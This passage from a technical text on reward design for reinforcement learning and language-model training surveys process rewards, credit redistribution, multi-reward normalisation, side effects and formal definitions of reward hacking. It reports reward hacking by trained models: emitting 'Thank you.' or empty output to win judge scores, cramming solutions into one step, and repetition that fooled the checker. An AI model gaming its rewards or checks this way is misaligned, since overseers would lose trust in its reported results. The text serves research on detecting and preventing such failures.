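Without a baseline, training on the sum makes all four steps more likely, including the wrong one. Training on the minimum makes every step up to the error less likely. This penalizes the two correct steps, but an outcome reward would also give them no credit in a failed solution.

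Ordinary training software can produce these returns if the designer first multiplies each score $r_i$ by a weight:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With a small T, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the sum of the weighted scores is close to the minimum. Cheng and colleagues trained with T = 0.1.

They also show the effect of the sum on a real solution, which has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. Under the sum, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six calculation steps had negative returns. A model that learns from these returns will plan and never calculate. Under the minimum form, with a milder T of 1, all nine returns were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

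For the main experiments, they trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. One version of each model received only process rewards, one only outcome rewards, and one process rewards on every problem plus outcome rewards on a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, with process rewards in the minimum form:

| Model | Before training | Process rewards | Outcome rewards | Both |
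|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

When process scores were added in the usual way, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, well below the untrained model's.

Models trained with the minimum form of process rewards needed only about 30% as many training steps as the outcome-only model to reach the same accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark. They also learned from problems without known answers, which an outcome reward cannot use. In the combined version, about 7,200 of the 8,000 problems had no known answers.

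The 53.3% for the combined version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B calls for some caution because it depends heavily on one benchmark, AMC23, where that version scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. Without AMC23, the three versions average between 45.3% and 46.0%. For the other two base models, the combined version still leads by at least 2.5 points when AMC23 is excluded. All these figures come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, so they leave out any later decline.

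### What a learned judge misses

In every run with process rewards alone, the model eventually learned to raise its score without solving problems (reward hacking). The minimum form delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In one run, the process score rose at step 270 while the share of correct answers dropped sharply.

In these cases the model had learned to write something like "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The judge gave these responses high scores because they contain no mistakes, and it could not detect from the text so far that no solution would follow. Using the minimum step score does not prevent this, since a response with a single harmless step has no low-scoring step. Adding outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems kept training stable, because such responses never match a known answer.

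Another failure came from how Cheng and colleagues first compared responses. They subtracted the average step score of the other responses from each step's score, which penalised long solutions more than short ones with the same overall score. The model began putting its whole solution into one step, which left the judge no separate steps to check.

Outcome rewards can also fail. In a run with doubled process rewards, some responses repeated themselves at great length but still ended in an answer that the checking program accepted. The model learned to repeat itself, and its accuracy collapsed within five updates. Giving repetitive responses a reward of 0 hardly helped, because the model began repeating itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

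The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, tried process rewards, which score intermediate steps, early in the project and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists their reasons. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They also wrote that using a model to give process rewards "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that the reward model must itself be retrained. For the first version, R1-Zero, they used simple rules that check the answer and its format.

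The developers' report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), documents this kind of hacking with another learned judge, which scored the helpfulness of whole answers. Its scores rose during training while the model got worse at programming problems from Codeforces. This supports the developers' distrust of learned judges in general, though it doesn't test step scores.

Cheng and colleagues' runs support the objection about hacking when process rewards are used alone, but their combined version shows that such a judge can be used successfully. Their results provide little evidence about how hard it is to define a step, because the judge was trained on mathematical solutions already divided into steps. Defining a step is easier for agents that use tools or ask questions, since each call or question is a natural step.

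### Using step critiques to redistribute credit

A step score does not have to be used as a reward. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two uses of the same critiques in tasks where an agent has to ask questions before it can answer.

Outcome rewards work badly in these tasks. If the agent makes poor use of the replies, a good question gets no more reward than a bad one, so the agent does not learn to ask good questions. Without informative replies, it has little chance to learn how to use them. Zou and colleagues call this *information self-locking*.

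They showed this in a medical task by replacing every reply from the simulated patient with "Unknown". This lowered accuracy from 41.25% to 30.5% before training, but only from 61% to 55.5% after training with outcome rewards. The trained agent was more accurate but depended less on the patient's replies.

The critiques are crude. A question gets +1 if the reply contains new information and −1 if it doesn't. After every reply, the agent also updates its stated confidence in each possible answer, and the update gets +1 if confidence in the correct answer rises and −1 if it falls. Scoring the update requires the correct answer, which is available during training.

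The obvious use of these critiques is to add them to the reward. Zou and colleagues' method, AREW, instead adds them to the *advantage*, the number that tells the learning algorithm how much more or less likely to make each action:

$$A_t \leftarrow A_t + \lambda u_t, \qquad u_t = \begin{cases} +1/P & \text{if step } t \text{ has a positive critique} \\ -1/N & \text{if step } t \text{ has a negative critique} \end{cases}$$

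Here P and N are the numbers of positive and negative critiques in the episode, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustments always add up to zero. Suppose an agent asks three useful questions and one useless one. Adding +1 for each useful question and −1 for each useless one raises its return by 2, and three more useful questions would raise it by another 3. Under AREW, the useful questions share a total of λ whether there are three or six, so the agent cannot increase the total by asking more.

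The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. In one, the agent works out a user's preferences by asking the user to compare items. In the other, it diagnoses technical faults. Zou and colleagues reversed some of the critiques at random to test the effect of noise.

| Task | Critiques reversed | Outcome reward only | Critiques as added rewards | Critiques as redistributed credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
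| preferences | none | 18.3% | 73.7% | 80.3% |
| preferences | 20% | 18.3% | 32.3% | 65.0% |
| preferences | 50% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 30.3% |
| fault diagnosis | none | 21.3% | 33.0% | 36.0% |
| fault diagnosis | 20% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| fault diagnosis | 50% | 21.3% | 21.0% | 23.3% |

When the critiques are accurate, most of the gain comes from simply using them. In the preference task, even the plain added reward quadrupled the success rate. Redistribution did better in all six comparisons, but the 33-point difference at 20% noise probably overstates its advantage. In the same task, redistribution scored only 40% when 10% of the critiques were reversed, so the results do not fall steadily with noise. Critiques reversed half the time carry no information, but redistribution scored 12 points more with them than the outcome reward did alone. Differences of that size may therefore be chance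 variation between runs.

A more targeted test changed only negative critiques, making them positive. With 30% of them changed, agents trained on added rewards ended with 5.9 times as much positively rated text as negatively rated text and succeeded in 23.3% of cases. With redistributed rewards, the ratio was 1.6 and the success rate was 30.7%. This fits the explanation that added rewards lead the agent to collect positive critiques whether or not they are accurate.

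Zou and colleagues prove that redistribution makes an agent's questions more informative than an update that ignores critiques would, if the critiques are right more than half the time when steps are weighted by their influence. The proof applies to small updates, relies on simplifying assumptions, and doesn't guarantee task success. Redistribution leaves the reward unchanged, but it lacks the protection of potential-based shaping, because the extra term keeps pushing the agent towards positively rated steps even when it already has the best policy for the task. In the paper's experiments, a large λ sped up early learning and then often made performance collapse.

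The method also helped in a customer-service simulation, where both the agent and the user can carry out repairs. The agent learned to direct the user and neglected its own tools when trained with outcome rewards alone. Redistributing the credit led it to use its tools more, and the average reward after the same amount of training was 0.50 instead of 0.20.

### Several rewards for one answer

Developers also combine rewards for different qualities of the same answer, such as correctness, length and format. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to one prompt. To calculate each answer's advantage, GRPO adds up the answer's rewards, subtracts the group's mean total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals.

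Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that this division discards information. Take two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are (0, 1). If the other earns both, they are (0, 2). GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases. GDPO normalizes each reward separately before adding, which keeps them apart:

| Totals | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
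|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| (0, 2) | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

GDPO then rescales the advantages of the whole training batch together, so that they do not grow with the number of rewards.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also separate these two cases, but when Liu and colleagues tried this on a task where a model has to call the right tools in a prescribed format, none of the resulting answers had the correct format. GDPO does not resolve every tie either. Liu and colleagues say it can distinguish a case where three answers have rewards of (1, 1, 0) for one quality and (0, 0, 1) for another, but with equal weights the two normalized rewards cancel exactly.

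Separate normalization also changes the trade-off between the rewards. Suppose that in a group of 16 answers, one is correct and eight are short enough. Being correct then raises an answer's advantage by 4.0 and being short raises it by 1.9, even if both rewards have the same weight. If 15 of the 16 are short enough, being short also raises the advantage by 4.0. How much correctness the model should give up for brevity therefore varies between groups, so the weights in the reward function no longer fix it.

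In the experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO, often by a small margin. In the tool-calling task, averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly, compared with 76.3%. Training on mathematics combined a reward for correctness with one for staying under 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On problems from the AIME competition, a small DeepSeek-R1 model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO made its answers to these problems shorter but not more accurate. The share of answers over the length limit fell from 91.5% to 6.5%.

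The advantage may not hold in every setting. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, lists GDPO as an idea that failed.

An extra reward can be worthwhile even if it somewhat reduces performance. The DeepSeek-R1 developers found that one of their models mixed languages more and more during training. Adding a reward for consistent language stopped this. Results were similar in mathematics and slightly worse in programming, but they kept the reward because people find the output easier to read.

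### Paying for a step only if the goal is met

In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the models learned to give short answers within about 100 updates, while their accuracy dropped. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on the number of overlong answers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the reward for correct answers.

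The expected rewards may explain why the smaller weights made so little difference. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and being short adds w. A short answer then has a lower expected reward than a long one only if it lowers the chance of being correct by more than w. At w = 1 this is impossible, even if the short answer is always wrong. At w = 0.5, the short answer would have to lower accuracy on that problem by more than 50 percentage points.

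Liu and colleagues address this by giving the length reward only if the answer is also correct, so a short wrong answer gets no reward. With w = 1, a short answer is preferable only if its chance of being correct is more than 50% of a long answer's chance, and with w = 0.25, only if it is more than 80% of that chance. The gated reward fails the test for separate terms, so correctness and length have to belong in the same term.

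The following results are for a DeepSeek-R1 model with seven billion parameters, trained with GDPO:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, plain length reward | Accuracy, gated | Too long, plain length reward | Too long, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 53.1% | 57.7% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| AMC | 84.0% | 85.9% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Olympiad | 59.7% | 60.8% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| MATH | 93.9% | 93.9% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Minerva | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

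Gating improved accuracy most on AIME, the benchmark with the most overlong answers before training, but it also produced more overlong answers on every benchmark. The tradeoff was worse with GRPO. Overlong answers on AIME rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy improved there but fell on three of the other four benchmarks.

Gating does more harm when the gated rewards are meant to guide an untrained agent. In the earlier task with 20 parts, such an agent would receive the gated rewards for parts only when it completed the whole task, about once in a million episodes, so those rewards could not help it find its first success. By contrast, the models in Liu and colleagues' experiments could already solve many of the problems, and they received the correctness reward whether or not their answers were brief.

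Verma therefore recommends giving partial credit while the reward is stuck at zero, and gating on correctness once the model starts to exploit a reward with several terms. Liu and colleagues' general formula also allows a compromise, in which the gate opens when the main reward reaches a chosen threshold, such as passing half of the tests in a programming task. A lower threshold gives guidance earlier, but it also rewards programs that do not work.

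## Checking a reward function for omissions, wrong weights and exploitable terms

A designer can use a joint term, a potential or a gate to repair a known fault. To find unknown faults, the designer can study the written formula first, then score a few trajectories (sequences of states and actions) by hand, and train an agent last. Training comes last because the first two checks can find faults without a training run.

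### Variables outside every scope

If no term of a reward function depends on a variable, that variable affects the return only through its effect on other variables. In the ring of four machines, the reward is the number of working machines, and rebooting carries no penalty. When all four work, doing nothing leaves an average of 3.80 machines working at the next step, while rebooting one leaves 3.85. The optimal policy therefore reboots a healthy machine whenever none has failed, though this raises the return by only about 0.11. If each reboot also kills a running process worth more than that, the agent repeatedly does damage that doesn't lower its reward.

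The designer can look for such omissions by listing everything each action changes and asking which of those changes anyone would mind. Variables like the office robot's location still don't need their own terms.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how harmful an omission can be. In its model, a person cares about several quantities and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so raising one eventually means lowering another. The agent's reward depends on only some of these quantities, and the agent raises that reward as far as it can. If the process converges, every omitted quantity ends at its lowest possible level. Under one further condition, the person's utility falls below any given level if an omitted quantity can fall far enough.

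The condition is that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or bad. This typically holds because of diminishing returns, where each further unit of a quantity adds less utility for the resources it uses. Without diminishing returns, an omission can be harmless. For example, if utility is x + y and the resource limit is x + y ≤ 10, an agent whose reward omits y can move everything from y to x and leave utility at 10.

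Their example is a recommendation system with four quantities: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, but its reward includes only revenue and engagement:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Utility |
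|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| end | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises at first, so the reward would look sound in a short trial. The final loss is small here only because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The theorem's loss is unlimited only if some quantity can get much worse than that and the agent keeps optimising a fixed reward for as long as it can.

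Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is to make the agent keep the omitted quantities at their present levels, so that every gain in reward is a gain in utility. But in the example the system already uses all its resources at the start, so it could not improve. The second is to keep revising the reward to cover the quantities that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. At the start these are revenue and engagement, and the designer should stop the agent or change the reward when all four quantities reach 5. This works if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer checks.

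### Asking which variables may change

An agent that leaves every unmentioned variable alone is safe but may be useless, so it helps to find out which variables it may change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) do this for factored MDPs. Their agent knows the whole model and sorts the state variables into three groups: free to change, locked, and unknown. It treats unknown variables as locked until the user says otherwise. A linear program finds the best policy under this restriction. It solves for the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state, and fixes that number at zero for states where a locked or unknown variable differs from its initial value.

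In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room as quickly as possible. If it takes the shortest route, it dirties a carpet. On two other routes it has to move a box and open a door, and on a slower one it only has to open the door. The boxes may contain something fragile, and the user may want the door shut.

To find which variables to ask the user about, the planner first assumes that every unknown variable is free to change. The best policy then crosses the carpet, so the planner adds the carpet to its list. Next it locks the carpet and plans again, which adds a box and the door. It repeats this with different combinations of the listed variables locked until no new variable appears. A third box and another door are never added because no best policy would change them, whatever the user's answers. The final list has four variables, which have 16 combinations, and a pruning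 rule lets the planner skip 11 of them. In the worst case, each relevant variable doubles the work, but irrelevant variables add no combinations.

A user may be willing to answer only one question. Suppose that crossing the carpet takes 2 minutes, going through the door takes 4, and a route that changes nothing takes 10. If the robot asks only about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits but the door would have been fine. The robot then takes the 10-minute route and wastes 6 minutes. If it asks only about the door, the worst case is that the door must stay shut but the carpet would have been fine, which wastes 8 minutes, so it should ask about the carpet. Zhang and colleagues also choose a question about k variables to minimize this worst-case loss, or *regret*.

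The tests used 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets. The method always found a question as good as the one found by exhaustive search, and it took much less time for larger questions. A simpler method, which adds one promising group of variables after another, did nearly as well for small questions. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

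Zhang, Durfee and Singh's later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the case where the robot has no policy that it knows to be safe. Its algorithm asks the user about as few variables as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. Neither method can ask about a variable missing from the model. If an open door lets the cat escape and the model doesn't include the cat, the user has to think of the cat when the robot asks about the door.

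### Exchange rates implied by the weights

Once every important variable has a term, the designer can check the weights. A weight means little on its own, but the exchange rate between two weights implies how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another, and people can accept or reject that trade-off. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) derives such rates from published reward functions for self-driving cars.

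They compare three trips: a car that stays parked, a car that reaches its destination, and a car that crashes halfway. With G for the return of a trip, the reward is indifferent between parking and driving when the chance p of arriving safely satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrives}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crashes}}$$

If a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, spread evenly over the route, and a crash loses 100, a parked car scores 0 and a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 100 = −50. The equation then gives p = 1/3, or one successful trip for every two crashes. That is one crash every 10 kilometres, yet driving still scores as well as staying parked. For the break-even point to be one crash per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be 10 million points, the value of 100,000 successful trips. With a penalty below 50, even a certain crash halfway scores higher than staying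 parked.

That last mistake was common in published rewards. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely, nine of which gave enough information for this calculation. Seven of the nine rewards ranked the crash above the parked car. Even the strictest of the nine would allow a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers do in the United States, by a rough estimate. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Neither point could explain gaps of this size across the whole group.

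Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low, because an agent that loses 10 million points per crash early in training soon learns not to move. Knox and colleagues argue, however, that the acceptable risk belongs to the task and should not depend on the agent's current skill. A designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true size during training.

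Overlapping terms can also distort an exchange rate. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, the reward counts damage to the car twice. The designer can split the collision term into harm to people and harm to other property, and leave damage to the car to the repair term.

Terms in different units are hard to compare because a fine, an hour's delay and a frightened passenger have no common scale. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing them all in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which puts the cost of a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. People can disagree with that figure, but at least it is explicit. In practice, designers mostly set weights by trial and error.

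### Several written rewards as evidence about one goal

One set of weights has to work in every situation the agent will meet, but tuning it for one situation often spoils it for another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) presents a method in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment and an algorithm infers a common reward from them.

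Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per metre travelled and c points for crossing a carpet. In the first office, avoiding the carpet adds 10 metres. The designer wants the robot to go round and sets c = 20. Any value above 10 would have produced the same route, so this choice is evidence only that the true penalty is above 10. In the second office, going round adds 35 metres. The designer is happy for the robot to cross and sets c = 5, which is evidence that the true penalty is below 35. Although the designer chose two different values, any penalty between 10 and 35 would produce the intended route in both offices.

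Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this way of reading a reward in 2017 as *inverse reward design*. If w stands for the intended weights and w̃ for the written ones, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w)\,P(w)$$

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write w̃ if the behaviour it produces in the environment at hand scores well under w. It produces a range of plausible weights. In a third office, where going round adds 25 metres, the range from 10 to 35 does not determine what the robot should do, so the robot can ask or take the cautious route. If neither of the first two offices had stairs, a weight of zero on stairs is not evidence of whether the robot may use them.

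Ratner and colleagues report that designers worked faster, found the task easier and ended with better solutions when they wrote a separate reward for each environment than when they wrote one reward for all environments. The advantage was largest when the problem could be divided into simpler parts. If every environment contains every difficulty, writing a reward for one environment is no easier than writing one for all of them.

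### Ranking hand-made trajectories before training

The parked car and the crash are examples of a more general test. The designer writes down a few trajectories or simple policies, ranks them by the intended goal, computes their returns and compares the two orders. The most useful candidates are the mistakes that agents are known to make:

| Hand-made behaviour | Fault if its return is at least as high as that of the intended behaviour |
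|---|---|
| do nothing | the costs of acting outweigh the goal |
| fail at once | penalties for each step make an early end worthwhile |
| repeat one rewarded event until time runs out | the agent can collect a term without limit |
| finish all parts but one for certain, instead of risking all for a complete result | separate terms stand in for a joint goal |
| produce the measured result without the real one | the measurement can be fooled |

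A designer should also test the reward function on a policy that reaches a useful halfway state and stays there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which rewarding the halfway state only a twentieth as much as the final goal makes staying there the best policy.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, used this kind of test before training. A robot moves about a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can carry one unit of dirt to the bin at a time, or cover dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, so covering dirt and picking it up both raise the reading. The intended goal is dirt in the bin. Osei wrote one policy that covers dirt and one that delivers it, and ran both on 20 random layouts:

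| Policy | Final sensor reading | Units of dirt delivered |
|---|---|---|
| cover the dirt | 24.0 | 0 |
| deliver the dirt | 23.9 | 3.6 |

Covering dirt earns the same reward as delivering it and takes fewer steps. Consistent with the table, a neural network trained on the sensor reading had a final policy, after 500 episodes, that covered two units of dirt and delivered none. Scoring the two hand-written policies would have revealed this problem without the training run.

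### Reward hacking as a disagreement about order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn the comparison of orders into a definition. Call the intended reward R₁ and the written reward R₂, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under each. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

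$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from π′ to π then improves the written score but makes the real result worse. Finding one such pair proves that a reward is hackable, but a reward may still be hackable even if a hundred comparisons turn up none.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, where each clean room is worth 1. Suppose the written reward gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the written and true rewards never rank two plans in opposite orders, so the written reward is not hackable. If it gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. Wrong weights can have the same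 effect. A written reward of 1 per room is not hackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the last room is worth 3 instead, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two, but the written reward ranks it lower.

The reward for two rooms is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic has a written return of 1 and a real return of 1. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the bedroom with probability 0.9 has a lower written return, 0.9, but a higher real return, 1.9.

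Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every MDP with finitely many states and actions. If the agent may use any random policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that a return is a weighted sum:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{x,a} R(x,a)\,F_\pi(x,a)$$

Here $F_\pi(x,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $x$. These counts are the coordinates of a point representing the policy, and each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. When two rewards have different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The agent can take that step whenever its set of policies includes all small variations on some policy. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal under the written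 reward does not prevent this, because small variations remain possible.

For any finite list of policies, by contrast, there is always another reward that is informative and unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this theorem, that the policies' counts must not all lie on one line. It also proves that the same reversal is possible when the transition model is wrong instead of the reward, for almost any pair of models on a large set of policies. The best policies found by planning with estimated transition tables therefore also need to be tested in the real system.

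Potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive number pass this strict test because they preserve the whole ranking of policies. Nearly every other intermediate reward fails it, including many that work well. In the three-room example, the best policies under the written reward still clean the attic and the bedroom, and the reversal involves a policy that training would move away from. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict for this reason, and stress that a hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking.

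*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less demanding definition of reward hacking, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. The definition covers only written rewards that correlate with the intended reward under some reference policy, such as the system already in use. Hacking occurs when the policy that scores highest on the written reward does worse at the real goal than the reference policy. A designer who can measure the real goal can check a trained agent for this directly.

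### Separate measurements during training

A single training curve doesn't show which part of a reward the agent has learned to collect. If the designer logs each term separately, they can see early when a rising total comes entirely from one intermediate term. They also need to measure success at the task separately from the reward. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the written reward and the real one rise together until the real one suddenly collapses. They also cite a 2022 study in which training on deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

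When an agent fails at the task, the two measurements together help locate the fault. If the agent's return is higher than that of a hand-made successful trajectory, the reward is wrong, and better training will make matters worse. If its return is lower, the learning algorithm has not yet maximised the return. Knox and colleagues found that most of the driving papers they examined closely did not report returns, so it is unclear whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from poor learning. At least 13 of the 19 papers used intermediate rewards, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. Eight of these were among the ten papers examined closely, and none of the eight stated which part of the reward measured success and which part was guidance.

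To test whether the reward encourages a specific bad habit, the designer can copy a recorded trajectory that contains the habit and edit the habit out, changing as little else as possible. If the original has a higher return than the edited copy, the reward encourages the habit.

Many designers skip this analysis and adjust the reward until the agent behaves as they want. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. The resulting reward may suit only the algorithm and length of training used during tuning, and a later comparison between algorithms will favour that algorithm. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when the designer adjusts only a separate intermediate reward, or when the agent's behaviour changes the designer's mind about what the task is.

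*When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes a way to automate such adjustments. A language model writes a reward function for a small game, an agent trains on it for 500 episodes, and a program compares the average reward with the success rate. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests that the agent is collecting intermediate rewards without finishing. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, the guidance may be too weak. The language model receives this diagnosis and revises its code, up to three times.

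The most common faults in the first drafts were intermediate rewards that flooded the agent with reward and misunderstandings of the game's programming interface. In a game where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate rose from 2.3% without intermediate rewards to 97.6% with revised ones. In a harder game with corridors, it was 31.2% with first drafts and 86.7% after revision. But in an easier game with lava, it was 64% without intermediate rewards, 38% with a first draft and 54% after revision. Results in the corridor and lava games varied widely between runs.

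The diagnosis may contribute little to the improvement. Giving the model a fixed list of typical faults recovered much of the gain, whereas giving it only the training figures led to large drops in performance. When the first draft and the revisions used equally detailed instructions, revision showed no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models and two games. Writing four reward functions and keeping the best was competitive with revision for the same number of training episodes.

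The measure of success also has to fit the task. Simulated running has no point at which the agent has succeeded, and there the same rule raised false alarms and made the revised rewards worse. In the game with the key and the door, differences between the rewards the language model wrote accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in results (interval 66% to 100%). Training several agents on one draft would therefore have given little indication of how the next draft would perform.

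### Constraints in place of penalties

If no relative weighting of two terms seems acceptable, the designer can turn one of them into a constraint. Any fixed penalty lets the agent break a rule when the reward for doing so is large enough, but a constraint removes that option. For example, Zhang and colleagues forbid every state in which a locked variable has changed.

Absolute bans suit side effects that the agent can always avoid. A car banned from any risk of collision could never drive, so the designer has to limit the collision rate, for example to one per million kilometres. This limit still implies a penalty weight, because the best policy under the limit is also best for the reward minus some multiple of the collision count. But the designer states the acceptable rate and the planner computes the weight, which is easier than guessing a weight and discovering the rate afterwards. However,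 a limit can be impossible to meet, while a sum of terms always has a best policy.

Osei calls the repair in the cleaning experiment a constraint, but the agent trained with a fixed penalty. It lost 2 points each time it covered dirt and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Under its final policy, the agent covered no dirt and delivered two units. Its final sensor reading was 23, the same as for the agent without the penalty.

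The penalty works because of a simple piece of bookkeeping. Each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is either delivered, covered or still in the robot's hands at the end. Over a whole episode, therefore,

$$\text{gain in sensor reading} = \text{units delivered} + \text{units covered or still carried}$$

If we ignore discounting, subtracting twice the last quantity from the gain leaves a total reward of 1 for each unit delivered and −1 for each unit covered or still carried. Osei could correct the faulty reward with this penalty because Osei already knew both ways of cheating.

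The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of the penalty alone, because the repaired agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent slid back towards its old results even though the penalty was still there. The final policy also ended with the agent holding one unit of dirt, which counts as cheating under the method. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The grid starts with 20 cells that look clean, so the first agent's final reading of 23 is a gain of 3, but the bookkeeping check uses 2. All training used a single layout.

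A true constraint would end the episode, or block the action, once the robot had covered or abandoned K units. The number of deliveries would then be at least the gain in the sensor reading minus K in every episode, not just on average. With K = 1 and a gain of 3, the robot must have delivered at least two units. In a factored MDP, the cap needs one extra state variable to count violations. The guarantee doesn't rule out a robot that does nothing, since its gain is zero. It also holds only if the constraint counts every way to fool the sensor. If the robot could push dirt under the furniture, the reading would rise without a delivery or a counted violation, and the guarantee would no longer hold.
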